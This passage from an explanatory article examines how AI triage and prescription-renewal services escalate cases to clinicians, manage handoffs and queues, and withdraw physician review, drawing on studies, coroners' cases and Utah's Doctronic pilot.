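| Fixed red-flag rule | Dangers that clinicians foresaw and the patient mentioned | Unusual illnesses, unexpected wording, symptoms nobody asked about |
| Separate monitoring model | Mistakes that the second model does not share | Mistakes both models make, facts neither has |
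| The model's own uncertainty | Cases that look ambiguous | Confident mistakes |
| Patient or condition out of scope | Known groups, such as young children | People whose stated complaint is not the real one |
| Repeat contact or worsening | Illness that develops after the first advice | People who deteriorate fast or never write again |
| Request for a person | Worry that the AI did not pick up | People whom the AI has falsely reassured |

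Fixed rules have had a large live test in India. Nurses at Noora Health, a non-profit that supports new mothers and other patients after they leave hospital, answer more than 50,000 medical queries a month on WhatsApp. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that flags urgent messages for them. An LLM matches the patient's words to a list of 184 symptoms, and 231 rules written by clinicians determine whether those symptoms amount to an emergency. For example, reduced movement of the baby counts as an emergency only from the second trimester.

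On 427 test messages, the new system caught 81.0% of the 147 emergencies, while an LLM given only a list of danger signs caught 56.5%. An LLM with clinicians' full decision rules in its instructions did about as well as the new system (83.7%), so the improvement came mostly from writing down those rules. The new system keeps the rules outside the LLM, which makes mistakes easier to trace.

The new system still missed 28 of the 147 emergencies. Two misses from an earlier set of messages show how this happens. A pregnant woman reported a blood pressure of 167, but the relevant rule covered only women enrolled as having high-risk pregnancies. Another woman was past her due date, which was not on the list of symptoms. Once someone notices such a gap, clinicians can close it themselves, and they have added 48 rules since the launch in June 2026.

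In live use, the system has flagged 18.7% of 152,421 queries. Nurses marked 17.8% of those flags as false alarms, compared with 38% on the test messages. The live rate may be lower because the test messages were harder, or because busy nurses don't mark every false alarm. Nurses reported no increase in missed emergencies, but they may not have reported every miss either. Noora's nurses also answer unflagged messages, so a miss by the software is less dangerous there than in a service where clinicians see only escalated cases.

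Scope rules depend on the reason patients give for writing, and in the Boston trial of AMIE, two patients with excluded complaints got through the screening. A service can easily detect repeat contact if it links each patient's messages. A rule could send anyone who writes again about the same complaint within three days to a clinician, however the AI assesses the second message. Patients should not have to justify a request for a person, which was also one of AMIE's stop criteria.

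### Letting the model's doubt decide

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence is high enough and otherwise abstains. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's "reject option", which formalised the trade-off between making errors and declining to answer. A higher confidence threshold makes the remaining answers more reliable but leaves more cases for people.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a way to choose the threshold. The developer takes cases with known answers, calculates the error rate at each possible threshold, adds a margin for chance, and picks the most permissive threshold that still meets the target. This can cap the error rate among answered cases if future patients resemble those in the sample. But triage needs an extremely low cap. The invented service would meet a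 target of 0.1% despite its 500 misses, because they are only 0.06% of its 842,000 non-escalated contacts.

Learning to defer trains a system to choose between its own answer and a human's. The training data include human decisions as well as correct answers, so the system can learn where people do better than it does. If a model is unsure about a rash but doctors looking at the same photograph are wrong more often than the model, passing the case on would not help. To use this method, a triage service would need records of its clinicians' decisions and its patients' later outcomes.

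*Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* describes a system that looked for additional illnesses in medical records. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct, rose from 0.70 to 0.82, but only when it passed 49% to 54% of patients to humans. If the hypothetical service passed on half its contacts, its twelve physicians would receive about 1,370 a day, more than twice as many as they could see. There is also little experience of using these methods with LLMs. *ConfTriage* (2026), which applies them to lung nodules, reports no known earlier use of either with an LLM and a specialist in clinical triage.

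Simulations of both methods usually assume that a clinician who receives a deferred case decides as if no AI existed. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption by giving 259 American clinicians written cases of hospital patients with breathing failure. An AI estimated how likely each of three causes was. For one group, it withheld its wrong estimates and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician. For the causes it had estimated wrongly, clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time when they saw this message, 41% when they saw the wrong estimates, and 31% when they worked without AI.

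They had all confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not mean the AI had ruled out the condition. Some may still have read it that way, or they may have focused on the causes the AI did show. Deferral did reduce unnecessary treatment. For triage, the result suggests that an escalation should name the danger to rule out instead of reporting only that the AI is unsure.

### Whether the confidence means anything

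When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked six LLMs 2,000 medical exam questions each. The average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to nearly 13 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration. Averaged across models, the gap ranged from about 4 points to 14, depending on the specialty.

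A 6-point gap hardly matters at a 50% threshold, but it is larger than a 3.8% threshold. Exam questions don't show how well models estimate small risks, so a service would have to check that on its own patients.

A model's confidence is less reliable when information is missing. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, found GPT-5 well calibrated on ordinary exam questions, with about 81% confidence and 83% accuracy. But when they replaced the correct answer with "insufficient information", GPT-5 chose that option only 19% of the time. In a separate test, warning the models that details might be missing barely changed their confidence.

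However, GPT-5's average confidence fell to 69% when the correct answer was missing. Escalating every answer below 80% confidence would have stopped roughly three quarters of its wrong answers in that test, but it would also have held back many correct answers to the ordinary questions.

These models are no longer the newest, but newer releases were not always better calibrated in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a general test of 15 models. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) found that giving medical LLMs an explicit option to abstain made them more cautious, while larger models and more elaborate prompts brought little improvement. A triage model should therefore have "pass to a clinician" among its possible answers.

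In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), the model was generally less confident than its accuracy justified, except on cases that mixed signs of Alzheimer's disease and depression. On those, it was right in only four of nine trials, with an average confidence of 73%. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) reports a confidence filter for questions about medical images that flagged 10.6% of cases. Over 90% of the flagged cases were real errors, but the filter caught only half of all errors. Low confidence is therefore a good reason to escalate a case, but if another trigger has already started an escalation, the model's high confidence is a poor reason to cancel it.

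An uncertain model can also ask another question. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave three recent models 50 synthetic cases, each at four levels of completeness, and let them diagnose, request one more fact or pass the case to a clinician. The models did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations. Even with all the facts available, Qwen asked for more in half of the cases, while Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92%. Switching to another supplier's model could therefore change which patients reach a clinician, even if both models have equal medical knowledge.

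### What happened with Medicaid patients' messages

The best evidence on escalation from real patients' own words comes from Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied 2,000 messages that 1,679 patients in Virginia, Washington and Ohio sent to a care network between January 2023 and November 2025. Three physicians judged each message without seeing any AI output or, at first, each other's answers. The majority view was used, and a senior physician settled the remaining disagreements. They identified 165 hazards (8.2% of messages), which included mental health, substance use and pregnancy problems as well as emergencies.

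| Tool | Hazards caught, of 165 | Hazards missed | False alarms, of 1,835 harmless messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 53 | 112 | 252 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 116 | 237 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 162 | 10 |
| Keyword rules | 10 | 155 | 32 |
| Deployed software, first setting | 154 | 11 | 1,674 |
| Deployed software, second setting | 4 | 161 | 6 |

The LLMs missed most of the hazards despite instructions to err towards escalation. The network's own decision-support software caught many more at its first setting, but it flagged 91% of all messages. Flagging the same number at random would have caught about 151 hazards, only three fewer than the software did. The software's designers had penalised a missed hazard 25 times as heavily as a false alarm. That ratio is reasonable, but no ratio can help much if the software barely distinguishes dangerous messages from harmless ones.

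Monitoring one model with another also gave disappointing results. Gemini flagged almost nothing that Claude had not, so the pair caught no more than Claude alone. Judging by their published overlap, Claude and GPT-5.5 together caught about 63 hazards, compared with the roughly 86 they would have caught if their misses had been independent.

Basu and colleagues set a minimum of 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity (the share of harmless messages left unflagged) for triage without a physician. None of the single tools, 217 ensembles or 156 two-stage combinations met both minimums. They found workable settings for use with clinician review, but these require a lot of reviewing. Sending a clinician every message that at least two of the 13 tools flagged would catch 94% of the hazards, but clinicians would have to review 88% of the messages.

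The other 244 messages, which at most one tool flagged, still contained 10 hazards. That is 4.1%, about half the average rate and slightly above the 3.8% threshold that the 25-to-1 penalty implies. By that standard, these messages should also have gone to a clinician.

These results are much worse than those from the vignettes, where recent models caught nearly all emergencies. The tools received one message at a time and could not ask questions, and the patients wrote more colloquially than physicians do. GPT-5.5 caught 85% of the hazards in 41 scenarios scripted by physicians and 32% of those in the real messages. An AI that interviews its patients should do better, but how much better is unknown. If the invented service's AI recognised emergencies only as often as GPT-5.5 recognised hazards in the real messages, it would miss about 6,800 of 10,000 emergencies instead of 500.

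### Mistakes that trigger nothing

Escalation catches cases that the AI is unsure about or that meet a rule for escalation. It cannot catch a case that the AI confidently and wrongly judges harmless, unless the patient asks for a person or writes again. In the invented service, all 500 missed emergencies were among the 842,000 contacts that were not escalated, so even perfect handling of the 158,000 escalated contacts would not help any of those patients.

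Lowering the threshold would catch only some of the missed cases. Suppose the AI estimated the risk at 3% for 200 of the 500 and below 0.1% for the other 300. Moving the threshold from 4% to 2% would catch the 200. To catch the rest, the service would have to escalate patients at a tenth of the average risk, which would probably mean most of its patients. ChatGPT Health's missed asthma cases seem to belong to the second group, since at least one response included a warning sign but explained it away.

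The service also does not learn about these mistakes by itself, because only referred cases receive an expert's answer (Saketos and colleagues). If the system overestimates its accuracy on some type of case, it stops referring those cases and no longer receives the answers that would correct it. Saketos and colleagues propose assuming the worst plausible accuracy for each confidence level until the system has enough expert answers. This leads to more referrals at the start, when a new service is likely to have the fewest clinicians.

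### A specification for chest pain

For common dangerous complaints, a service can set fixed rules in advance instead of relying on the AI's estimate. Chest pain suits this approach because a threshold of around 1% would probably send nearly every adult with new chest pain to a clinician anyway. The specification below is an illustration, and a real service's clinicians would have to set and test the details.

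| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Who it covers | Any adult who mentions pain, pressure, tightness or burning in the chest, in any wording. The AI asks about chest discomfort whenever a patient reports breathlessness, faintness, new indigestion, or pain in the arm, back, neck or jaw. |
| Emergency trigger | The pain is present now and feels tight or heavy, spreads, has lasted over 15 minutes, or comes with breathlessness, sweating, nausea or faintness. An unclear answer counts as yes. |
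| Clinician trigger | All other chest pain, including pain that has stopped. The AI cannot assign self-care or a routine appointment. |
| Time limit | The emergency instruction goes out immediately, and a clinician phones within 5 minutes. Other patients speak to a clinician within 15 minutes. If nobody is free by then, the software tells them to go to an emergency department. |
| What the patient is told | In an emergency: "Call 911 now. This could be a heart attack. Do not drive yourself." Otherwise: when a clinician will phone, and to call 911 if the pain returns or gets worse. |
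| If the patient stops replying | After 2 minutes, the software sends the emergency instruction and alerts a clinician, who phones twice and then tries the patient's emergency contact. If the emergency trigger applied and nobody answers, the clinician asks the emergency services to check the patient's address. |

The AI gives the emergency instruction without waiting for approval, because a reviewer could only delay it. The AI can make a case more urgent, but only a clinician who has spoken to the patient can make it less urgent. The time limits stay the same when the queue is long, so a shortage of clinicians leads to more emergency department visits instead of a higher threshold. If 2% of the hypothetical service's contacts involved chest pain, about 55 patients a day would follow this path.

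The service has to confirm the patient's phone number and location at the start, since it may be too late to ask once the patient has stopped typing. Most patients who stop replying will be fine, but software cannot tell whether someone has lost interest or collapsed, so the case stays open until a clinician closes it.

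## What happens between escalation and care

When the invented service's AI recognises 9,500 emergencies, those patients still have to get care. Software can send a patient's information to a clinician in a second, but responsibility for the patient transfers only when someone accepts it.

Suppose delays, lost messages and wrong downgrades keep 2% of the 9,500 patients, or 190, from timely care. If diligent reviewers catch 90% of the AI's 500 misses, only 50 of those patients go without timely care. The handoff would then cause 190 of the 240 failures, or nearly four in five.

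Even a careful service can lose 2% of cases between escalation and care. The alert has to arrive, a clinician has to open it, the summary has to contain the decisive facts, someone has to reach the patient, and the patient has to go. If each of these five steps fails once in 250 cases, about 2% of cases are lost. The last step probably fails much more often, judging by how many patients did not follow the American COVID-19 tool's advice to seek emergency care.

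### Messages that nobody acts on

The closest human parallel is a case an English coroner described in *Mark Simpson* (Wilson, 2026). Simpson, 59, saw his GP about chest pain in May 2025. The GP referred him urgently to a cardiologist, but a hospital mix-up made the referral routine. In September he told NHS 111 that he had had chest pain for about seven hours. NHS 111 sent his practice a detailed summary, which a system that counted delivered messages would have recorded as a successful handoff. A member of staff without medical training read the summary but did not show it to a doctor or add it to his record, so the clinicians who saw him over the following weeks could not find it there. He died in October without having seen a cardiologist. The coroner concluded that an urgent appointment might have led to treatment that could have prevented his death at that time.

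In *Allan Hamilton* (Mutch, 2024), a man emailed his practice about breathing difficulties. The practice replied three days later to ask whether he still needed an appointment, and he died of pneumonia two days after that. The practice had no system for tracking such emails. The coroner found that he would probably not have died that day if he had seen a doctor on the day he wrote. In *Richard Moss* (Heath, 2025), a patient was referred to a chest pain clinic and died about eleven weeks later, before anyone had acted on the referral. The practice's software alerted colleagues to a new referral only if the doctor remembered to select that option. The coroner could not say that a working alert would have changed the outcome.

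*Digital tools for online consultation in general practice*, a 2024 report from England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), describes similar problems in services that rely on written requests. In one case, a patient with a history of skin cancer sent a second online request because a skin problem was getting worse. Administrative staff marked it as routine because they assumed the patient was already under follow-up. The cancer turned out to be a more aggressive type than the GP had first suspected. Investigators also saw several requests that staff had pasted into the wrong patient's notes.

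HSSIB's *Electronic patient record systems*, an interim report from August 2026, examines GPs' written requests for specialist advice. Specialists first responded to most requests within two working days, but took more than ten days to respond to about 15%. One GP asked for advice about a man with epilepsy who was having repeated seizures. After a month without a reply, the GP sent an urgent referral, which also went unanswered for over six weeks. The man died after a seizure at home while he waited. HSSIB could not estimate how often such delays cause harm, partly because general practices report few incidents. The 2% in the example above is therefore an assumption.

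A message can also reach the right doctor but go unread. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* describes the Boston trial of AMIE, where clinicians reported in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned (27%) that they had no chance to read the transcript or summary before the visit. They returned no survey for the other 38 visits, so the share of unread transcripts across all 98 visits could be anywhere from 16% to 55%. When a trainee doctor saw the patient, the researchers sent the transcript only to the trainee, not to the senior physician who oversaw the plan.

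Unread transcripts probably did little harm in that trial, because the visit still went ahead and the doctor could ask the same questions again. In an escalation-only service, the escalation message may be the only reason anyone contacts the patient. Emergency messages also have to stand out, because only about 26 of the hypothetical service's 433 daily escalations are emergencies.

### What to settle in advance

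In several of these cases, people could reasonably assume that someone else was dealing with the patient. A service can make that assumption less likely by deciding beforehand who takes each case, how fast, and what happens if they don't. The table extends the earlier chest pain rules to other complaints, with illustrative time limits.

| | Emergency | Same-day care | Routine appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
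| Who receives the case | The duty clinician, through a phone alert that keeps ringing | The clinician in charge of the same-day queue | A named clinician, who can ask the booking team to arrange the visit |
| What they receive | The danger to rule out, the patient's own words, phone number and location | The same, plus the transcript, medicines and allergies | The same as for same-day care |
| Time to accept the case | 2 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 working day |
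| Time to speak to the patient | 5 minutes | 2 hours | 3 working days |
| If nobody accepts it | The alert rings a second clinician, then the head of the shift. The patient already has the instruction to call 911. | The case goes to the duty clinician, and the software tells the patient where else to get care that day. | The case goes to the same-day queue. |
| What closes the case | The patient has reached emergency care, or a clinician has spoken to the patient and ruled out an emergency | A completed visit | A completed visit |

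Accepting a case should require a deliberate act, such as typing the main danger and the next step, because an automatic receipt shows only that a message arrived, and a click shows little more.

Software cannot be responsible for a patient, so each shift also needs a named clinician who is responsible for every escalation that nobody has accepted yet. Legal liability is a separate matter, but this working rule has to be clear to the staff on duty. RCS England, the surgeons' professional body, similarly says that advising on a patient the surgeon has never met is a significant responsibility and that lines of accountability must be clear. The rule should also cover what happens after the first call, because HSSIB found specialists asking GPs to order and interpret unfamiliar tests that the GPs did not think were their responsibility.

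### SBAR and I-PASS

Hospitals use structured formats so that the person handing over a patient doesn't forget anything important. One such format, SBAR, stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. For example, a 24-year-old man has worsening belly pain (situation). It began around his navel 14 hours ago and has moved to the lower right (background). He may have appendicitis (assessment). He needs to go to an emergency department today (recommendation).

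I-PASS adds a plan for what could go wrong and a reply from the person taking over.

| Part of I-PASS | The same patient |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | Urgent. He could get much worse within hours. |
| Patient summary | Man of 24 with belly pain that has moved to the lower right, nausea and no appetite. |
| Action list | Phone him by 3 p.m. Tell the emergency department to expect him. |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | If he misses two calls, phone his partner. If he says that the pain has suddenly gone, he still has to go, because his appendix may have burst. |
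| Synthesis by receiver | The clinician repeats the main points, asks questions and accepts the case. |

The main evidence that structured handoffs reduce harm is *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Nine hospitals trained junior doctors on children's wards to use I-PASS, a structured handoff method, and researchers looked for errors in 10,740 admissions in total before and after the training. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm from care fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100 admissions. Spoken handoffs took about as long as before, roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

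The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals could explain part of the improvement. But the rate of unpreventable harm hardly changed, as one would expect if better handoffs made the difference. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, an evidence review by the American government's health research agency, AHRQ, reports that errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals and rose at one.

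Later results are mixed. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) reports that harm from poor handoffs fell by 47% across 32 hospitals. That figure comes from surveys of the trainee doctors using the method, and several of the researchers hold shares in a company that teaches it. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) reports better handoffs for 18 months but no significant change in readmissions. AHRQ found two randomised trials of I-PASS. Neither showed a significant effect on patients' outcomes, though many of the outcomes, such as length of stay, were too crude to reveal a modest benefit. AHRQ rates the evidence for I-PASS as moderate and for SBAR as low. I-PASS probably reduces harm from handoffs between human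 clinicians, but the 30% figure may be somewhat high.

It is hard to say how much of this would carry over to an AI. AHRQ's review covers handoffs within a single hospital unit, mostly between doctors at a change of shift. An AI's escalation is much more like the handoffs that the review distinguishes from these, in which a new team takes over because the patient needs a different kind of care. Besides introducing a mnemonic, the hospitals also ran workshops and role-play, had senior doctors observe handoffs and give feedback, and campaigned to change habits.

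An LLM also fails differently from a tired junior doctor. It can fill in every handoff heading every time, but what it writes may be untrue. People skip headings and other steps. In *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* (Tufts, Damron and Flesher, 2020), doctors at a hospital that already used I-PASS stated the severity of illness in only 13% of handoffs, and the receiver summarised the case back in only 25%, which rose to 37% after retraining. An LLM should easily fix the first problem, but it cannot fix the second because the clinician receiving the handoff has to give the summary.

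### When the summary is wrong

*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested LLM-written notes for patients moving from an emergency department to a hospital ward, using 1,600 patients' records. The LLM's notes scored 4.06 out of 5 for safety, compared with 4.50 for physicians' notes, and none of the LLM's notes posed a critical risk. Newer models would probably do better on the same records. But a hospital record contains test results and other clinicians' notes, whereas a triage summary may be based on one short chat.

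More recent evidence comes from AI scribes, which write notes from conversations between doctors and patients. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put the same 142 consultations through three commercial products. Of the 565 resulting notes, 31.3% contained at least one error that AI models could not refute despite a determined attempt. The rate was 24.8% excluding wrong names and dates that a linked patient record might have prevented. These figures depend heavily on how strict the checking is. In a sample, the share of notes with an error ranged from 28% to 97% under different standards.

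Two of the three products wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations, where no examination was possible. Such errors could be very dangerous in triage. If a summary of a text chat says that the patient's abdomen is soft and painless to touch, the clinician may rule out appendicitis even though nobody has examined the patient. A service can prevent this mistake by barring examination findings from chat summaries, except what patients report about themselves.

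Omissions are harder to catch. They made up 54% to 86% of the errors in earlier audits that Fox and colleagues cite, and appeared in 15.4% of the notes in their own audit. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), tested AI checkers that compared notes with transcripts. The checkers scored a faulty note below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would give about 50%. The checkers improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the more sensitive of two such methods flagged only 36.9% of the notes with an omission, along with 6.2% of complete notes.

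Until checkers get better, the safest design makes a wrong summary matter less. The clinician can see the patient's own words next to the summary and start the call by asking the patient to describe the problem again. Asking again takes a minute or two and can also bring out facts the patient never gave the AI.

### How waiting times grow

An accurate summary doesn't help a patient while it sits in a queue. If patients contact a single clinician at random times and some cases take much longer than others, a standard formula gives the average wait:

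**average wait = *T* × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*)**

*T* is the average time per patient, and *ρ* is the load, the share of the clinician's time that patients take up. The wait grows steeply with load because it is divided by the clinician's spare time, 1 − *ρ*. Going from 80% to 90% load halves the spare time and more than doubles the wait.

The invented service has twelve physicians working eight-hour shifts around the clock, so four are on duty at any time. If each sees 40 patients a shift, or one every 12 minutes, the service can handle 480 patients a day. Its 433 daily escalations would therefore use about 90% of that capacity.

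| Load | Average wait, one clinician working alone | Average wait, four clinicians sharing one queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 minutes | 1 minute |
| 70% | 28 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 80% | 48 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 48 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 95% | 3 hours 48 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 98% | 9 hours 48 minutes | 2 hours 23 minutes |

At 90% load, each of the four physicians has about six free minutes an hour, but nearly half of the patients wait longer than the 15 minutes that the chest pain rules allow, and about one in nine waits more than an hour. Adding a fifth physician to every shift would cut the average wait from 24 minutes to less than 4. With four physicians, the average wait would roughly double if the AI unnecessarily escalated 15.8% of the harmless contacts instead of 15%.

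These figures are based on constant demand and no patients giving up. Real demand has peaks, so patients who write at busy times would wait longer than the table suggests. The physicians' pace may also be too fast. HSSIB cites British Medical Association advice that a GP should have no more than 25 patient contacts a day to deliver safe care. At that pace, the twelve physicians could see 300 patients a day, and the queue would grow by 133 every day.

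Seeing the most urgent patients first greatly shortens their wait. If the AI gives priority to a quarter of the escalations, those patients wait about 3 minutes on average and the others about 31. But any emergency patient the AI leaves out of the priority group waits longer than they would in a single queue.

Some English practices keep their queues short by closing the online form once they reach a daily limit, sometimes within minutes of opening. HSSIB investigators saw a father come to a practice at 9:30am, after a night shift, because his son was unwell. The form had already closed and no appointments were left, so the receptionist told him to call NHS 111. Practices said they set limits for safety, partly because unread requests carry unknown risk. That worry is reasonable, but turning a request away does not reduce the risk to the patient, and it leaves the patient out of the waiting-time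 figures.

### Checking that the patient got care

In closed-loop follow-up, a service keeps a case open until it has evidence that the care took place, not just that a referral was sent or an appointment booked. HSSIB describes a patient with blood in the urine whose referral a hospital cancelled by mistake, without telling the patient or the GP. Six months later the patient sought help again and turned out to have womb cancer that required major surgery. A list of referrals with no completed visit could have exposed the mistake within weeks. Some English practices keep such lists in their own spreadsheets because they find patients hard to track in the national referral system.

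Automated booking needs the same check. At Astrana Health, an American medical group that uses AI agents to answer calls, people confirm that appointments were really booked and tell the clinician when the AI has arranged a visit for the next day, according to TechTarget's *AI fills front office staffing gaps, but who manages the AI?*

Patients miss appointments for many reasons, and only follow-up can distinguish a patient who has recovered from one who has collapsed. Two of the 100 patients who finished a chat in the Boston trial did not attend their visit. One had recovered. The other had a video appointment, but she was outside Massachusetts and state law required her to be in the state for it. The researchers checked both patients' records and found that they had later seen their own doctors and come to no harm.

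Safety-netting means telling patients which changes should bring them back, and checking on them afterwards. Good advice specifies the change, the time limit and the place to go: "If the pain moves to the lower right, or is no better by 8 tonight, go to the emergency department." GPs told HSSIB that they valued specialists' replies with this kind of advice. They complained about replies that only told them to treat the patient and refer again, without saying when.

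Advice alone leaves it entirely to the patient to recognise when he needs help and to seek it. After Simpson had seven hours of chest pain, NHS 111 told him to call an ambulance if the pain became dramatically worse or he felt breathless. He did not tell his family about the call. A month later, practice staff advised him to get help at once if the pain returned, and two days after that his partner found him unresponsive. Safety-netting cannot replace urgent assessment because some illnesses give no further warning.

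Checking on patients the AI has escalated takes fairly little staff time. If the hypothetical service messages each of them the next day and 20% don't reply, staff would have to phone about 87 patients a day. At three minutes a call, that would take a little over four hours.

The same message could help the 500 patients whose emergencies the AI missed, because it does not depend on the AI recognising the danger. If it brought 40% of them back in time, 200 more patients would get the care they needed. But the service would have to send it to all 2,307 patients a day whom the AI does not escalate. If 3% of those replied that they felt worse, clinicians would have 69 more patients to call, for a total of 502 a day. They can see only 480, so the service would have to hire more clinicians first.

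## How much review can be removed, and on what evidence

If each review takes four minutes and a full-time clinician works 1,600 clinical hours a year, reviewing all 1,000,000 of the hypothetical service's contacts takes about 42 clinicians. Reviewing only the 158,000 escalated cases takes about 7. That frees about 35 clinicians, but nobody would then review the 842,000 cases the AI did not escalate, including the 500 emergencies it missed.

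If those 35 clinicians catch 40% of the emergencies the AI misses, 200 patients get care in time, which works out to about 280 hours of reading per patient helped. If a better AI missed only 100 emergencies, the same amount of reading would help 40 patients, or about 1,400 hours for each.

The reviewing clinicians might also do more good handling escalations. Adding a fifth physician to every escalation shift would take about 5.5 full-time posts. If the shorter queue lowered the share of recognised emergencies that go without timely care by one percentage point, 95 more patients would get timely care. That is about 17 patients per post, compared with 6 for reading the cases that the AI did not escalate. The one-point improvement is an assumption, but it shows why a service concerned with safety might want to reassign reviewers, not only save their salaries.

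### Utah's schedule

The most explicit public schedule for withdrawing review comes from Utah, which allows an AI system made by the telehealth company Doctronic to renew prescriptions. The programme shows how a regulator decides when physicians may stop checking an AI's work. Its results cannot show whether AI triage is safe, because the system does not triage new symptoms and its patients already have a diagnosis and a drug that a clinician chose.

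A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software compares the photo with Surescripts, a national record of dispensed prescriptions, and the AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent changes in health and whether the drug still works. The AI can then approve a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If the records conflict or the case looks complicated, it passes the patient to a physician. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose, and its list of about 190 drugs excludes controlled substances and injections.

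The parties signed the agreement in October 2025. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the renewal has gone out |
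| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The agreement's review phases count patients, regardless of which class of drug they take. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported in January 2026 that physicians would instead review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The state has since changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval.

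The agreement sorts the drugs into at least nine classes. If each class counts as a separate group, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance, 250 for each, instead of 250 in total. Counting prescriptions instead of patients makes the requirement somewhat weaker, because one person with three prescriptions counts three times. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately for a second prescription, and some for a third (*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*).

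The agreement also requires Doctronic to measure, in phase one, how often the AI approves a renewal, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. It sets no minimum for any of these figures.

### What physicians found in the first five months

The state published the first five months' results in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, that means:

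| The AI's decision | The physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information, such as a laboratory result | 65 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Thought it overly cautious | 87 |

Without review, the AI would have sent the 65 questioned renewals to a pharmacy without anyone asking for the missing information. Most of the patients would probably have come to no harm. A second physician reviewed these cases and usually thought the first had not needed to ask. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two physicians found the AI's decision appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals. Neither did in about 22 of every 1,000 requests. If Doctronic handled 100,000 requests a year without review, it would issue about 2,200 such renewals.

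How much harm they would do depends on what the missing information would have shown. About three months after the launch, the state reported in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and the physicians as posing no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". This is reassuring about typical cases, but a few months of one small programme could easily miss a rare serious error.

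The 97% figure is also biased in the AI's favor, because the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned. The second physician might have questioned some of the other 91% too. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the state's medical board, clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. To test this properly, two physicians would have to review the same cases independently, including those where the first physician saw no problem.

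A bigger weakness is that the reviewers, who worked for Doctronic, judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists information missing from a record of dispensed drugs, including kidney tests, blood pressure readings, a recent pregnancy, and a hospital's decision to stop the drug. If the patient does not mention these either, the AI and the physician can agree on a dangerous renewal.

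The office decided against requiring access to full medical records. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share them or book a free video visit, and note the reason if they declined. A strict requirement would exclude many of the people the programme is meant to help, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The office also pointed out that pharmacists and telehealth companies already renew some prescriptions without full records. But it acknowledged that pharmacists and emergency doctors can use other information, and that records matter most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's patients have.

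Adam Oskowitz, a physician and Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Without the 87 overly cautious escalations, physicians would have about a third fewer escalations to handle. But the 91% agreement rate comes from the more cautious system, and nobody would know whether it still held after the change. The state says it is in no hurry to reduce overcaution.

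### The medical board's objections

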